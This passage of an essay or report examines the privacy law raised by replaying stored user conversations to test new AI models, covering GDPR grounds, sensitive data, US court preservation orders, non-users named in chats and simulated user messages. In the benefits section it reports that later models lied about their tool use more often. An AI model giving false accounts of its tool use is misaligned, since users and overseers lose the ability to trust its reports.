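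Business customers have more protection. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. But since June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts and replies from its most capable class of models for 30 days on every platform for safety work, so business customers can no longer use those models without having their data stored.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who could be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. OpenAI promises not to re-identify people in its de-identified data. California's privacy law requires such a promise before a company can treat data as de-identified, but the GDPR test is whether identification is realistic. After the attacks on Anthropic's published interviews, a company could hardly claim that nobody in a million conversations is identifiable. In September 2025 the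 EU's Court of Justice accepted that the same records can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another who cannot trace them to a person. That helps an outside tester more than it helps OpenAI, which holds the account details.

A company needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one, but it takes a clear affirmative act, and leaving a setting on doesn't count. OpenAI relies instead on "legitimate interests" to improve its services and do research, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026). Google does the same. *Opinion 28/2024*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains how this ground applies to AI models. A company must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must check that people's own interests don't outweigh it.

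Preventing harm to users easily meets the first condition. For the second, OpenAI could point out that forecasts based on WildChat were worse than those based on recent private conversations. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that gap justifies using 1.3 million private conversations, although a much smaller sample would miss rarer faults.

The third condition depends partly on what users expect and how the processing affects them. Replay has little direct effect, because the company makes no decision about the user and nobody receives the new reply. Expectations are a bigger problem, since few people who ask for help with a spreadsheet expect a later model to answer the same request. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests, and OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13.

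In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. That decision helps AI developers, but people expect more privacy in a chat with an assistant than in a public post.

Users send messages to get answers, and a company may use those messages for something else only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards apply. The rules are more permissive for scientific research. OpenAI can argue that replay isn't a new purpose because it told users about model improvement and research from the start. This argument is reasonable for recent records but weaker for any company that collected its records under narrower terms.

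The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and research under certain national or EU laws, but not legitimate interests. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate the items, the prohibition covers all of the data, even if only one item is sensitive.

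Health information may be the hardest legal problem for replay. Filters can't reliably remove every mention of an illness, and OpenAI wouldn't want them to. The 20 faults it tests for include poor responses on mental health and self-harm, which it can measure only with conversations about those subjects. If it dropped those conversations to comply with the law, it could no longer check for failures that could lead to someone's death.

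People can ask a company to erase their data, and they can object when its legal basis for using the data is legitimate interests. But a company that can no longer tell whose record it holds doesn't have to re-identify it to answer such a request, unless the person supplies information that makes a match possible. The exception in OpenAI's deletion terms relies on the same idea. Keeping no list that links users to the records helps protect their identities, but it also means the treasurer can delete her conversation and still leave a de-identified copy in the test set. OpenAI could avoid keeping that copy indefinitely by setting an expiry date for every replay record, which wouldn't require knowing whose it was.

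In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, if they limit the data they use in training and testing and give people an unconditional right to object. Another provision would allow leftover sensitive data in AI development if the company tries to avoid collecting it and removes what it finds, or protects it where removal would take disproportionate effort. The first change would help replay considerably. The second suits replay poorly because it covers sensitive data that remains despite efforts to exclude it, while a test of how a model handles self-harm needs conversations about self-harm.

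### American practice and court orders

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Companies mainly have to keep their privacy promises, and the Federal Trade Commission can act when they don't. In February 2024 the commission warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data they already hold could be unfair or deceptive. California and some other states give residents rights over their data, such as having it deleted.

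American courts can override a company's deletion promises. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered Temporary Chats and chats that users had deleted, and lasted until late September. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

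Besides the old conversations, a replay archive contains new replies from each candidate model and often a grader's explanation of what was wrong with them. If a family sued over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal relative, its lawyers would want to know whether earlier replays had shown the fault, and those replays contain other people's conversations. Early deletion would protect those people, but a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence. A sensible compromise is to delete the conversations on a fixed schedule and keep the fault rates, except where the law requires keeping more.

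### People who agreed to nothing

The choir's conductor did not consent to anything, even if the treasurer did, and her hip operation is in the record because someone else typed it. Under the GDPR, the conductor has the same rights over that information as the treasurer has over her own. A company that gets information about the conductor from someone else normally has to tell her, but it can skip this if it would take disproportionate effort, as it would for the millions of people mentioned in chats.

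In practice she can do very little. The training switch is in the treasurer's account. If she wrote to the company, its staff would have to search other people's conversations for her name, and de-identification would already have removed it from the replay copy. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a separate Non-User Privacy Policy for people who don't use its products, but she has no reason to look for it, so it helps her only slightly.

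The companies put much of the responsibility on users. Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires users to make sure they have the rights and permissions for whatever they enter, and Google tells users to upload only content they have rights to. That makes some sense for a confidential contract, but it is unrealistic to expect a choir's volunteer treasurer to ask every member for permission before she uses a model to sort a list of fees.

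Agents make the problem much larger. If a user lets Claude read content in a connected service, that content becomes part of the user's input under the same policy. An assistant that searches an inbox for one invoice may bring dozens of other people's emails into the record. A developer could drop connected content from its replays, but the agent's later steps would then make no sense. It would be better to leave such sessions out unless the user has specifically agreed to their use in testing, even though forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues then won't cover them.

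### Words the user never wrote

Replay can also add false information about a real person. When a user simulator takes over from the treasurer at turn 8, it writes messages in her voice. To make the test harder, it might have her admit that she borrowed from the choir's account and wants the totals to hide it. The record would then contain an invented confession directly after seven of her real messages.

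The GDPR covers false statements and opinions about an identifiable person as well as facts, and a company must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. False text about a person harms nobody while it stays in a test system and everyone who handles it knows that a model wrote it. It becomes dangerous when it leaks, when a lawyer obtains it in a lawsuit, or when someone copies it into a training set without its labels. If details in the real messages still identify the user, a reader could easily believe a confession that the model wrote.

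OpenAI's method of generating a single new reply mostly avoids this problem because it invents no messages from the user. The candidate model might still say something false about her, but it would do so as the assistant. The problem is greatest with simulators that imitate one particular person, like the five that Zhu and colleagues trained on volunteers' conversations, and developers should build them only with that person's consent. For ordinary tests, a simulator needs the user's task and the facts so far, but not her name or style. The developer should also label every invented message as such and store it apart from the real record.

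### One record, twenty models

A user who leaves the training switch on may imagine that the conversation will be used only once. OpenAI's comparison of testing methods lists reusing prefixes and graders as a way to save effort. If a company kept records for five years and tested a new model every three months, one conversation could pass through 20 candidates, each adding its own reply. Later candidates may also be better at inferring who the user is, so a record that was reasonably safe when the company stored it may not stay safe.

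However, the developer has little reason to keep records that long for forecasts, since recent conversations probably predict behaviour better. Old records are mainly useful for checking that a known fault hasn't returned. A developer could do this with a small set of heavily rewritten failures, since the test doesn't have to represent ordinary use.

### Whether the benefit justifies the use

OpenAI argues that replay shows how a model is likely to behave before its faults affect users. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On a service that wrote 100 million replies a day, that would be about 142,000 more such replies daily. A replay can detect the increase without showing anyone a bad reply, whereas a trial release exposes real users to such replies, and they, like the people whose records are replayed, usually haven't agreed to be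 test subjects. If models do the grading, nobody else has to read the old messages.

This argument depends on the company acting on what it learns. OpenAI says the method has informed fixes and decisions about releases, but its summary gives no example. If a company replayed a million conversations and then released the model unchanged regardless of the results, users would have given up some privacy for very little benefit.

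The case against replaying records without consent is that people should decide what others do with their words, even when no harm follows. The Austrian privacy group noyb argued similarly in 2025 that Meta needed people's opt-in consent to train AI on their posts. Replay is less intrusive than training in one respect, because the model doesn't learn from the text, but chats often contain things people would never post. OpenAI argued in the copyright case that the conversations of users uninvolved in the dispute shouldn't be handed over, even de-identified. Giving conversations to an opponent's lawyers is worse than processing them in-house, but the users had no say in either.

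Researchers can ask for volunteers, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest in calling for open collections of conversations shared with consent. But volunteers will probably leave out their most sensitive conversations, so the conversations they share are a poor replacement for a random sample. For tests inside a company, an opt-out seems defensible for ordinary chats if the company de-identifies the records, deletes them on schedule and stops each replay after one reply. Publishing records, using connected accounts and simulating users go beyond what people could reasonably expect from a setting about training, and need explicit agreement.

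Users also can't make a real choice about testing if nobody tells them about it. OpenAI already respects the training setting when it replays ChatGPT conversations, and it could say so next to that setting.
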